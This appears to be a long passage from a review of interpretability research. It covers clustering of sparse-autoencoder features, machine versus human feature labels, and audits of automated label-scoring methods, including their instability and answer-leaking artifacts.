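In 2024, two groups tested clusters of SAE features on a larger scale. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues asked whether features that are active together also have similar decoder vectors. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features were active in the same block of 256 tokens. They used these co-occurrences to group the features into a few large clusters, which they called lobes. They then clustered the decoder vectors separately and measured how well the two clusterings agreed, using adjusted mutual information, which is corrected for chance like the ARI.

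The match was 954 standard deviations above the result with shuffled cluster labels. In a second test, a classifier predicted each feature's lobe from its decoder vector, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher than with random vectors. Chance can't explain either result. But the number of standard deviations doesn't measure the strength of a relationship. With thousands of features, the shuffled results hardly vary, so even a modest match lies far outside them. Random vectors are also a weak baseline because they have no structure.

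Li and colleagues named the lobes afterwards and did not test the names separately. They counted which lobe was most active on each type of document and chose names from a chart of the counts. One lobe dominated on code and mathematics, another on chat and parliamentary debates, and a third on scientific papers. The names are based on whole documents, so they avoid the problem with short token lists. The naming is somewhat circular, though, because features that are active in the same documents were likely to form lobes that match document types. The lobes' relation to the decoder vectors is more independent evidence, but it supports the lobes rather than their names.

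Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for clusters that represent one thing in several dimensions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They divided about 25,000 GPT-2 features into 1,000 clusters by decoder similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and scored the shape of the resulting points with two indices. The separability index measures how much a point's position along one axis reveals about its position along the other, taking the minimum over all rotations. It is near zero if two independent quantities could explain the shape. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band, and it is high if the points mostly lie along a line. A circle has a high separability index because its axes depend on each other, and a low mixture index because no narrow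 band holds most of its points.

Of the 1,000 clusters, days of the week ranked 9th on a combination of the two scores, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. Three random clusters would all land in the top 28 about twice in 100,000 tries. However, Engels and colleagues had already picked these three by eye from plots of roughly 500 clusters, because they looked like circles. The ranks show that the scores can detect a shape that people had already noticed. They are weaker evidence that other high-scoring clusters mean anything, and the researchers weren't sure whether they had missed the meaning of some of those. The ranking also depends on how one combines the scores, and months fell to 105th under another method.

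For Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 clusters by hand. They found the days and months again, but no other obvious cases. They also varied the similarity threshold and found the weekday cluster over a fairly wide range of values. Below that range all the features merged into one cluster, and above it each feature was its own cluster.

By 2026 researchers had found this weekday circle in several models, which makes it about as stable as any structure of this kind, but it was still uncertain what the circle represents. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the model's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, and they took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

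Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the comparison with a control, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the activation along the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. Weekdays in nearly 33,000 passages of ordinary web text fell into seven separate groups, with almost nothing in between. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is seven distinct states in calendar order. "Days of the week" is therefore still a good name for the cluster, but "time of the week" would have been wrong.

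## Machine labels compared with human labels

An enrichment test needs a label for every feature in the dictionary, so researchers use language models to write the labels and check each one. These labels are very cheap and often score as well as human labels. In most comparisons, though, a language model does the scoring, and people have checked far fewer labels.

### An explainer and a scorer

The method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues' *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (OpenAI, 2023). They showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 and asked for a short explanation of the pattern. Then they gave GPT-4 the explanation and a passage, and had it predict the neuron's activation on each token. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the explanation scored.

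OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found high error rates even among the most confident explanations.

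In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted automated neuron labeling to SAE features, which are easier to label than neurons. They ran ten million tokens of web text through two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B) forty 32-token passages, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and it generated one short label. They then tested the label by having a scorer use it to distinguish other passages that activate the feature from passages that don't.

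Some features activate too rarely to be labeled. In a Gemma dictionary with 131,000 features per layer, about 15% were never active in ten million tokens, and another 15% were active at most 200 times.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation is the original test, in which the scorer predicts a strength for every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real strengths, so only the pattern matters and not the scale. Here is an invented item for a feature in the cooking cluster, with predictions from two rival names:

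| | Peel | the | carrots | and | slice | them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Predicted from "cooking" | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Predicted from "instructions" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

"Cooking" scores 0.91 and "instructions" scores 0.99. Either would count as an excellent label.

Detection is a simpler task, in which the scorer judges whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. Paulo and colleagues show the scorer a worked example with a label about positions in American football, specifically the tight end. A passage that mentions "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" should get a 1, and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* should get a 0.

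In fuzzing, the scorer sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the right tokens are marked. For example, "tight end" is correctly marked in the Gronkowski passage, while "about" and "men" are incorrectly marked in a sentence about line coaches.

Even these model answers are debatable. The detection example gives a 0 to a passage about a defensive end and a 1 to a passage about tackles and a guard, although the label seems to fit both equally well.

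The argument for yes-or-no questions is that a typical feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a good label should mainly separate active passages from inactive ones. Researchers usually run simulation mostly on passages where the feature is active. A July 2024 post from EleutherAI, the research group where most of the team work, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a simulator that marks every "stop" will still do well if it sees few passages where the feature is inactive. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow and will miss the active passages where "stop" follows "won't".

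Detection and fuzzing scores can also disagree, because detection tests a label against whole passages and fuzzing tests it against marked tokens. The explainer described one Gemma feature as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. This label scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. A scorer can easily recognise a marked "is" as a linking verb, but nearly every English passage contains a linking verb, so the label hardly helps to predict which passages activate the feature.

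The median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while a randomly chosen label scored 0.51 on both. A scorer using a typical label therefore classifies about three in four items correctly. Such labels are useful, but many could still be wrong or vague.

The quality of a machine label depends heavily on which passages the explainer is given. For one feature, the forty passages that activated it most strongly led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths led to a broader label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest passages produced a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while passages from the whole range produced a label about prepositions and articles, which missed the theme and scored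 0.54. Using the whole range gave better scores on average, but labels are cheap enough that a researcher can generate both and keep the better one.

### What a million labels cost

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels for a million features costs $200. Scoring costs more. These are their estimates for 100,000 features with 100 passages each:

| Score | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
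|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The $200 figure is probably too low. At the price per token implied by the scoring costs, the forty passages alone would cost more than $400 per million features. Checking a label still costs several times as much as writing it, which makes skipping the check tempting.

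Both sums are small compared with the cost of human reading. Judging a million features once would cost about $900,000 at the pace and pay of the DECODE experts. Labeling each of the 12 million active features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary and giving it a detection score would cost roughly $75,000 with Llama as the scorer.

### People as judges of single labels

To find out which score comes closest to human opinion, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 passages. The scale ran from 1, for a label unrelated to the text, to 4, for a label that describes the activation of the tokens. They averaged the ratings for each label and compared the ranking with the rankings from the automated scores:

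| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

Surprisal scoring measures how much a label helps a language model predict the passage, and embedding scoring measures how similar the numerical summaries of the label and the passage are. Both match human opinion much less closely.

With only 81 labels, the 95% interval for fuzzing's correlation runs from about 0.55 to 0.79, so its lead over simulation and detection is uncertain. Even a correlation of 0.69 accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in the human ranking. The ratings concern how well a label fits a given passage, so a label broad enough to fit almost anything could be rated highly.

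The evidence on whether people write better labels than models has changed since 2023. In the EleutherAI post, Gonçalo Paulo, one of the researchers, labelled 35 features of a GPT-2 dictionary by hand, while models labelled 350. The post concludes that the human and model labels are similar, and the later paper reports similar scores for labels by a person, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This doesn't quite contradict the 2023 result, because the earlier work studied neurons and used contractors as well as researchers. A comparison with one person and 35 features is also too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. The scoring method may also put the person at a disadvantage. EleutherAI points out that people don't write explanations to maximise fuzzing and detection scores, and that explanations people find good might need a different test. For example, a person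 might write "warnings not to stop" and expect readers to fill in the details. Ameisen and colleagues preferred human labels for their graphs.

The three annotators in *C²R* made nearly the same predictions as GPT-5-mini, which suggests that people and models mostly apply a label in the same way. If so, a model can replace a person as the scorer, but a wrong label will mislead both.

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had models write labels in a structured language instead of free English. These labels were as accurate as ordinary ones but shorter and more consistent, and in user studies they helped people form accurate ideas of what features do. Consistency should be especially useful for clusters, because counting how many members share a label is only possible if "cooking verbs" and "culinary actions" are written the same way.

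### Groups made by a machine

Machine-made names for clusters are as old as machine-made labels for neurons. Bills and colleagues, quoted in Willison (2023), embedded each neuron's explanation, clustered the embeddings, and asked GPT-4 to label each cluster. A name made this way is two steps removed from the text, so a mistake in the explanations carries over into the name.

Patel and colleagues use a similar chain for supernodes. They worked with features from Gemma-2-2B's transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs. For each feature in a graph, GPT-5 mini read five activating passages and the tokens that the feature most promotes or suppresses, and wrote a description of 10 to 35 words. The same model then formed groups in three phases, with the original prompt and the three likeliest next tokens in view:

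1. It read descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposed named groups, and left out features that seemed irrelevant to the prompt.
2. It went through the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigned each one to an existing group, left it ungrouped or, rarely, started a new group.
3. It reviewed the result, merged equivalent groups, moved misplaced features, renamed unclear groups and dropped irrelevant ones.

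The instructions separate features that represent a concept from features that predict it, so features active on "Texas" and features that make the model output "Texas" go into different groups. They also limit names to five words and discourage groups based on grammar or punctuation.

Grouping the features by machine costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with about 585. At those prices, there would be little reason to group them by hand if the machine's results were equally good.

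Patel and colleagues compared the machine's groups with those in 15 human-annotated graphs by giving a language model two quizzes. In feature detection, the model gets a description of the group and ten feature descriptions, and must pick the one that belongs to the group. In text detection, it gets ten passages and must pick the five that activate features in the group.

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped | Features per group |
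|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 4.9 |
| Machine, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 4.0 |
| Machine, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Machine, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | | |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | | |

The first two machine rows are the fairest comparison because their groups are about as large as the human ones. In those rows, machine labels score 14 to 17 percentage points higher than human labels on feature detection and match them on text detection.

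### Why the machine has an advantage

GPT-5 mini's groups score higher than the human groups when the feature quiz uses descriptions, but not when it uses passages. The passage result is more trustworthy. GPT-5 mini formed its groups by reading feature descriptions, so a quiz on whether descriptions belong together favors it. Human annotators read the passages and can group features by their role in a particular prompt, even when the descriptions look unrelated. Including a "synergy" feature in a Michael Jordan group might be perceptive, but it would lower their score on the description quiz.

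Even in random groups, whose members have nothing in common, the judge found the right member 22% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This is probably because a model wrote each group's description from its members' descriptions, so the question can contain traces of a member's own wording. The problem affects human and machine groups alike, but it means that scores should be compared with 22% rather than 10%.

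Another reason for the full run's score of 93.4% is that the wrong options in its quiz are easy to reject. They come from ungrouped features, and a full run groups everything relevant and leaves out grammar and noise. Human annotators leave about 94% of a graph ungrouped, which surely includes some features that would fit one of their groups.

Since GPT-5 mini described the features, grouped them and judged the result, it might also have favoured its own work. Patel and colleagues checked this by repeating the quizzes with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges. The machine's large lead on feature detection remained, so a judge's preference for its own groups can't be the main cause of that lead. On text detection, the human groups slightly beat the full machine run, by 81.9% to 81.3% with Gemini and 72.0% to 70.9% with Claude. All three judges read GPT-5 mini's descriptions, so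 changing the judge doesn't remove the advantage that comes from the descriptions.

In the quizzes, the judge used a new description that a model had written from each group's members, whether humans or a machine had made the group. The results therefore compare ways of sorting features and don't test the original names, so a badly named group could still score well.

Differences of a point or two mean little with 15 graphs. Three of the prompts are versions of the Michael Jordan question in different languages and three are analogies about Mexico, so the prompts cover only about eight distinct tasks. Still, the results suggest that the machine's groups are about as coherent as human ones on simple prompts.

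In one example, a Spanish prompt asks which season follows spring. The machine named a group "say summer", while the human annotators had a general group for seasons and times of year. The machine's name is more helpful for understanding the model's answer. But the pipeline had access to the model's upcoming output, the Spanish word for summer, which would make the name an easy guess.

### Capitals and sums

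In a second test, Patel and colleagues used 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model should first work out the state and then its capital, so a good annotation should include a group for the state. The pipeline produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. It missed the relevant features in two others, and the graph for the last one contained none.

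The 97 hits are weaker evidence than they seem, because a hit required only that the group's name match the expected place. GPT-5 mini could have used the fact that Dallas is in Texas to give a loosely related group the expected name. But it was instructed to take names only from the feature descriptions, and suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, so most of the hits are probably real. A good control would be to shuffle the descriptions among the features and count how often "Texas" still appears.

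Arithmetic was much less successful. Lindsey and colleagues had found that a language model adds numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 additions to see whether it would reveal this, and had a model sort the 1,885 group names it produced:

| What the name describes | Groups | Share |
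|---|---|---|
| A token in the prompt, such as a digit or plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| A number about to appear in the output | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

Other names included "year digits" and "digits and currency". These names reasonably summarize the ordinary text where the features are active, but they don't explain how a model adds 114 and 405. A feature for sums that end in a particular digit looks like a vague number feature unless someone tests it on sums.

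The arithmetic groups still scored 87% on feature detection, higher than the human groups on the reference graphs. Their text detection score was lower, at 70%, which was a partial warning sign. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals a meaningful structure. In the cooking example, "words found in recipes" would also be a coherent name, but a reader still wouldn't know what the features do.

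The feature descriptions can be flawed before any grouping begins, and every later step depends on them. When a judge saw the evidence for one feature and had to choose its description from ten, it chose the wrong one 20% of the time.

The pipeline does at least leave out units that are hard to interpret. On the capitals prompts, it grouped 60% of transcoder features but only 22% of the model's individual neurons, which often lack a single clear meaning.

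Machine labels can also help people choose what to inspect. Patel and colleagues had another model rate how interesting their 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia snippets were, then read ten of them and found two worth reporting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model under study was about to write "Fork". The graph contained groups for rivers although the text hadn't mentioned water, which suggested that the model was already preparing to name a river. A few wrong labels hardly matter for this use, because a person looks at the graph before drawing a conclusion.

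### Systems that check their own labels

One way to improve on a list of descriptions is to test the features on new text. Patel and colleagues mention probe prompting, a method by Birardi and Paulo that has a language model write prompts related to the original question, then groups features by how they respond. They also mention ADAG, which clusters neurons by their connections in the graph and uses descriptions only afterwards, if at all, to explain the clusters.

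An agent can write new text to test a specific doubt about a feature's explanation. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built an agent that proposes competing explanations of a feature, writes prompts to tell them apart, and revises the explanations based on the results. They report that this produces better explanations than a single attempt, both for Gemma-2 features and for neurons in another type of model. The system also keeps a record of its tests that a person can inspect. OpenAI had already found in 2023 that explanations scored higher after GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its explanations to fit the activations. Such tests work only if the agent proposes the right competing explanation.

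A second look at the same examples takes less work but catches fewer errors. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) trained an SAE to find kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read up to fifty words in context for each feature, decided whether they formed a coherent group, and wrote a label. In a second pass, it saw the label with examples and could keep it, replace it or reject the feature. Tjuatja and Neubig then rewrote slightly wrong labels and discarded features whose labels they couldn't repair, for example because fewer than ten of the examples fitted.

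The second pass can remove careless labels, but it starts from an existing label, which risks the anchoring seen in the DECODE sessions. If people record how many labels they change, they can also estimate the machine's error rate.

Tjuatja and Neubig also tested eight labels on new text. Each label named a specific string, such as a tab or a quotation mark, and they predicted which of two models would produce that string more often when generating text freely. Six of the eight predictions were confirmed at the 5% significance level, many more than expected by chance.

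In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether cluster descriptions distinguish the clusters from each other. They used SAE features to sort documents into clusters and had a model describe each cluster. A model then used only these descriptions to assign every document to one of the clusters. A cluster's accuracy is the share of its documents that the model assigned back to it. With three clusters of 1,000 solutions to school maths problems, random assignment would give an accuracy of about a third.

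| Cluster description (shortened) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Procedural solutions with words like "First" and "Then" | 75% |
| Direct solutions | 73% |
| Reasoning with connectors like "so" and "since" | 55% |

The last description is evidently too loose, since a solution can contain both "so" and "then". The researchers also used ordinary embeddings to make clusters based on subject matter, which had accuracies of 42%, 94% and 98%. Topic names can be very easy to apply, although the one with 42% did worse than every name for a style of reasoning.

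The same quiz would work for clusters of features, and people could take it as easily as a model. They would read the names of several clusters and match unlabelled passages to them. If neighbouring clusters were named "cooking" and "instructions", a few recipes would be enough to show that the names overlap.

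## Audits of automated scores

People who label thousands of features by machine use the scores to decide which labels need a human reader. This works only if repeating the test gives a feature roughly the same score and the score depends on the label. Audits published in 2026 found problems with both conditions, though some of their headline figures make the problems look worse than the underlying results do.

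### Repeating the test

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features many times, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They varied the text collection (four), the random draw of example passages (five), the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini) and the wording of each label (three paraphrases).

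Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used a score called purity, which is unrelated to cluster purity. A model rates how clearly each passage expresses the label, and purity is high if the passages that express it have the strongest activations.

They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

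Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between different features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score when the procedure changes. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, so differences between features account for three quarters of the variance in scores. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values from 0.75 as good. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores for one feature differ more than scores for different features.

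Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

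Rewording a label hardly changes its simulation or detection score, but drawing new passages from the same text changes every score a great deal. Differences between text collections are easier to justify, because a feature can mean different things in different collections. Within one collection, a feature's score should not depend on which ten of its top hundred passages were sampled.

All five draws gave one Pythia feature nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking that the labels agree therefore doesn't show that the scores agree.

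### Stable averages and unstable rankings

The two explainers had almost the same average detection score on Pythia, 0.643 and 0.637, and their scores had an ICC of 0.75. Yet the published overlap figures imply that their lists of the ten best features shared only one feature. Someone studying the ten most interpretable features would therefore have examined almost entirely different features depending on the explainer, which the averages do not show.

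The overlap was even smaller between draws of passages. Two top-ten lists based on simulation scores shared less than half a feature on average, about the same as two random lists would. Top-ten lists based on detection scores shared about nine features when the labels were reworded.

Ties probably explain some of the reshuffling. The detection scores in the published examples differ by multiples of 0.05, as would be expected if each score came from ten active and ten inactive passages. In the experiment with different draws, the standard deviation across features was only about 0.06, so one more correct answer could move a feature past many others in the ranking. Rankings of features with nearly equal scores are bound to be unstable, but this may not matter to a researcher who only needs to separate good labels from useless ones.

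Some averages were also unstable, with Pythia's average simulation score ranging from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. Each average covers more than 200 features, so chance differences between passages should move it by only a few hundredths. The averages for Apertus rose and fell in the same order, so something about the draws must have affected all the features alike. One possible cause is a random seed that picked the same places in every feature's list of passages.

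The ICC for draws counts a shared shift like this as inconsistency, even though the shift doesn't change the order of the features. The published averages and standard deviations suggest that removing the shift would raise Pythia's ICC for simulation from −0.02 to about 0.12, which is still poor, so the shift isn't the main problem.

Some of the instability may be specific to this implementation. Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as a prediction for every token, but their published prompt calls for one number per text. If they ran it that way with ten texts, chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of about 0.3. Their fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, so there was little to measure consistently. Paulo and colleagues reported a typical fuzzing score of 0.76. The conclusion that fuzzing is unreliable may therefore not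 hold when the scorer does well.

### Comparing whole dictionaries

The audit's main conclusion is that the procedure accounts for more of the variation in scores than SAE design does. For detection on Pythia, van der Ben and colleagues attribute 60% of the variance to the choice of text and 1% to the choice among three SAE designs.

This comparison may understate the effect of the design. The average detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four collections of text and from 0.657 to 0.678 across the three designs. These ranges are similar, so most of the 60% must come from changes in the scores of individual features. The analysis can't detect a similar effect of the design, because features in different dictionaries can't be paired up.

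The result therefore casts more doubt on the score of a single feature than on a comparison of average scores between two dictionaries scored in the same way. Comparisons between papers are still risky because a change of text could reverse the ranking of two designs. Average simulation scores on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across texts and from 0.60 to 0.76 across designs.

A cluster's average score is an intermediate case between the score of a single feature and the average over a whole dictionary. Averaging the scores of forty members removes much of the noise that is independent across features, but none of a shift that affects them all.

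### Answering without the label

Even a repeatable score would be useless if the test items gave away the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such giveaways in 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia. Language models had judged marked tokens in these runs for 500 random features of a GPT-2 Small dictionary.

A run has twenty active passages and five inactive ones. Neuronpedia cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the strongest token is usually the ninth, as it was in 91.3% of active passages. The scoring code then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum, which nearly always includes the ninth.

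Inactive passages have no activations to mark, so the code marks tokens at random positions. It restarts the random sampler from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same positions in every inactive passage of a run, and almost never on the ninth token.

Chen therefore tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. It needs neither the label nor the words. The measure was balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds of passage equal weight:

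$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(a + (1 - b)\right)$$

Here $a$ is the share of active passages that get a "yes" and $b$ is the share of inactive passages that do. Always answering "yes" would be right for 20 of the 25 passages, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. The ninth-token rule scored 0.979, while the language models that read the labels scored 0.838.

The runs do not record which tokens were marked for the models, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the current scoring code and had to infer which version the runs used. The marks' positions in the inactive passages are uncertain. If they were placed uniformly at random, the ninth-token rule would score only 0.880 and would no longer clearly outscore the models.

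Inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9, because the code used different thresholds to count tokens for the two kinds. A rule that answered "no" whenever a passage had the number of marks used for inactive passages scored 0.969. The rule doesn't depend on where the marks are, so the items give away the answers even if the reconstruction has the positions wrong.

### Whether the scorers noticed

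The instructions did not describe how the items were constructed, and there is little sign that the language models used this information. This can be checked directly on the few passages where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer. For each of three scorers, these were eleven active passages without a mark on the ninth token and five inactive passages with one.

The three scorers accepted nine, nine and ten of the eleven active passages, and each rejected all five inactive ones. A scorer that followed the rule would have got all sixteen wrong. These results exclude heavy reliance on the position of the marks, but sixteen passages are too few to exclude a slight influence.

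It is less clear whether the scorers used the number of marks. They did somewhat better on features for which the counting rule also did well, with rank correlations of about 0.3. The scorers may have used the count, or the same features may be easy for both methods. For example, a feature that is active on one distinctive word has few marks and a simple label.

Chen argues that a score is evidence about a label only if it beats every rule that ignores the label and drops when the labels are shuffled. Requiring both seems too strict when the scorer is a general-purpose language model with no information about how the items were made. If such a model scores 0.84 with the right label and 0.5 with a shuffled one, it is using the label, even if someone who knows the code could write a rule that scores as well without it. Paulo and colleagues found scores near 0.5 for random labels.

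The stricter standard makes more sense for a scorer trained on similar items. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens are active in Neuronpedia's stored passages. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.53 with the real activations of new features. The same model trained without any labels reached 0.44, or 83% of that. For the version with labels, the correlation fell to 0.19 on ordinary web text without the centred passages. A laboratory that trained a small scorer this way and tested it only on stored passages would greatly overestimate its accuracy.

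Other pipelines reveal the answers in different ways. EleutherAI's current scoring code no longer centres the passages by default, but it marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every inactive passage, and a rule based on that mark scores 0.978. Ten of each feature's fifty test passages had also been shown to the explainer, so a label could score well by describing those particular passages.

OpenAI's 2023 neuron data list the five passages with the strongest activations first. Predicting activity on every token in those five passages and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 did not see the order, but the comparison shows how much of a simulation score can come from recognising the right passages without knowing which tokens matter.

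### Scores on ordinary text

To remove the position cue, Chen cut 64-token passages from web text so that the strongest token could be anywhere in the passage. Each of 49 features had about five active passages and five random ones. Predicting activity at the centre now gave a correlation of 0.003, and the best fixed position gave 0.015.

The main scorer in this test was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Its average simulation score was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen used the public version of Jev and declares no affiliation with or funding from TypeSafe AI, which does not disclose the model's training data. Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so the conclusion that models can use labels on clean text doesn't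 depend on Jev.

Jev had scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred passages. The drop to 0.331 isn't entirely due to the position cue, because the new passages were also longer and more of them were inactive. The order of the features stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so the centred passages may have inflated the scores without much changing which features scored best.

Among the 49 features with several stored labels, Jev picked the same best label on both sets of passages for 36, when chance would give about half. But the best label differed between two halves of the same set 25% to 31% of the time, about as often as between halves of different sets. Ten passages per feature were evidently too few to identify the best label reliably, so a small difference in score between "cooking" and "instructions" in the cooking cluster would be weak evidence about which name is better.

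### Scores for partly random features

A label can also pass all these tests when training had little to do with the feature it describes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while holding some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. They scored 200 features from each dictionary by having GPT-4o-mini write a label for each feature and then decide which of 100 passages activated it. Half of the passages did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

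Features from a fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on average, compared with 0.87 for features whose decoder vectors had to stay close to their random starting points. The labels for the constrained features included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which could plausibly have come from the fully trained SAE.

"Close to random" leaves more freedom than it suggests. Each decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting vector $\mathbf{r}$. Training could therefore turn it into

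$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ have length 1 and $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any given concept, so the decoder vector could reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a direction that the model really uses.

The encoder, which determines when a feature is active, was trained without restriction. Automated scores test only when a feature is active, so it isn't surprising that restricting the decoder barely lowered them. Fixing the encoder at random values is a harder test, and only about 30% of the features then scored above 0.7. The scores can evidently distinguish a trained dictionary from a much more random one.

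A figure of 30% is high for features with random encoders, but the activations come from a trained model, so some random directions will pick out recognisable groups of texts, as they did in BERT.

Chen cites *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2026), which found that SAEs get good scores even on language models with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing about language, but different words still produce different activations. An SAE could plausibly find a feature that is active only on "peel", and the label "the word 'peel'" would perfectly predict when it is active.

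A good score for a random feature can be correct. If the feature is active only on kind words, "kind words" correctly describes when it is active, and someone can use it to find kind words in a collection of text. But the score is no evidence that the model learned the concept or uses it.

### Recovering known features

Nobody knows which features a perfect dictionary for a real model would contain. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also made artificial activations from a known list of 3,200 true features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, by adding up about 20 at a time. The SAEs were given matching settings, with 3,200 features and 20 active at a time.

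In the more realistic version, some true features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. A feature counted as recovered if any decoder vector pointed in nearly the same direction.

Those two figures conflict less than they seem to, because with the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of the features account for more than half of all activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data while missing nearly all the rare features, and the designs recovered almost only the most common ones. If real dictionaries behave the same way, a cluster built from them may leave out the rare members of a topic, and no score for the features that are present would reveal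 this.

It is uncertain how far the result carries over to real text. The true features were active independently of each other, unlike concepts in real text, and packing 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions is hard. Recovery can also depend heavily on the choice of design. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs almost none. The artificial data also contain no text, so they can't be used to test whether the wrong features would have received convincing labels.

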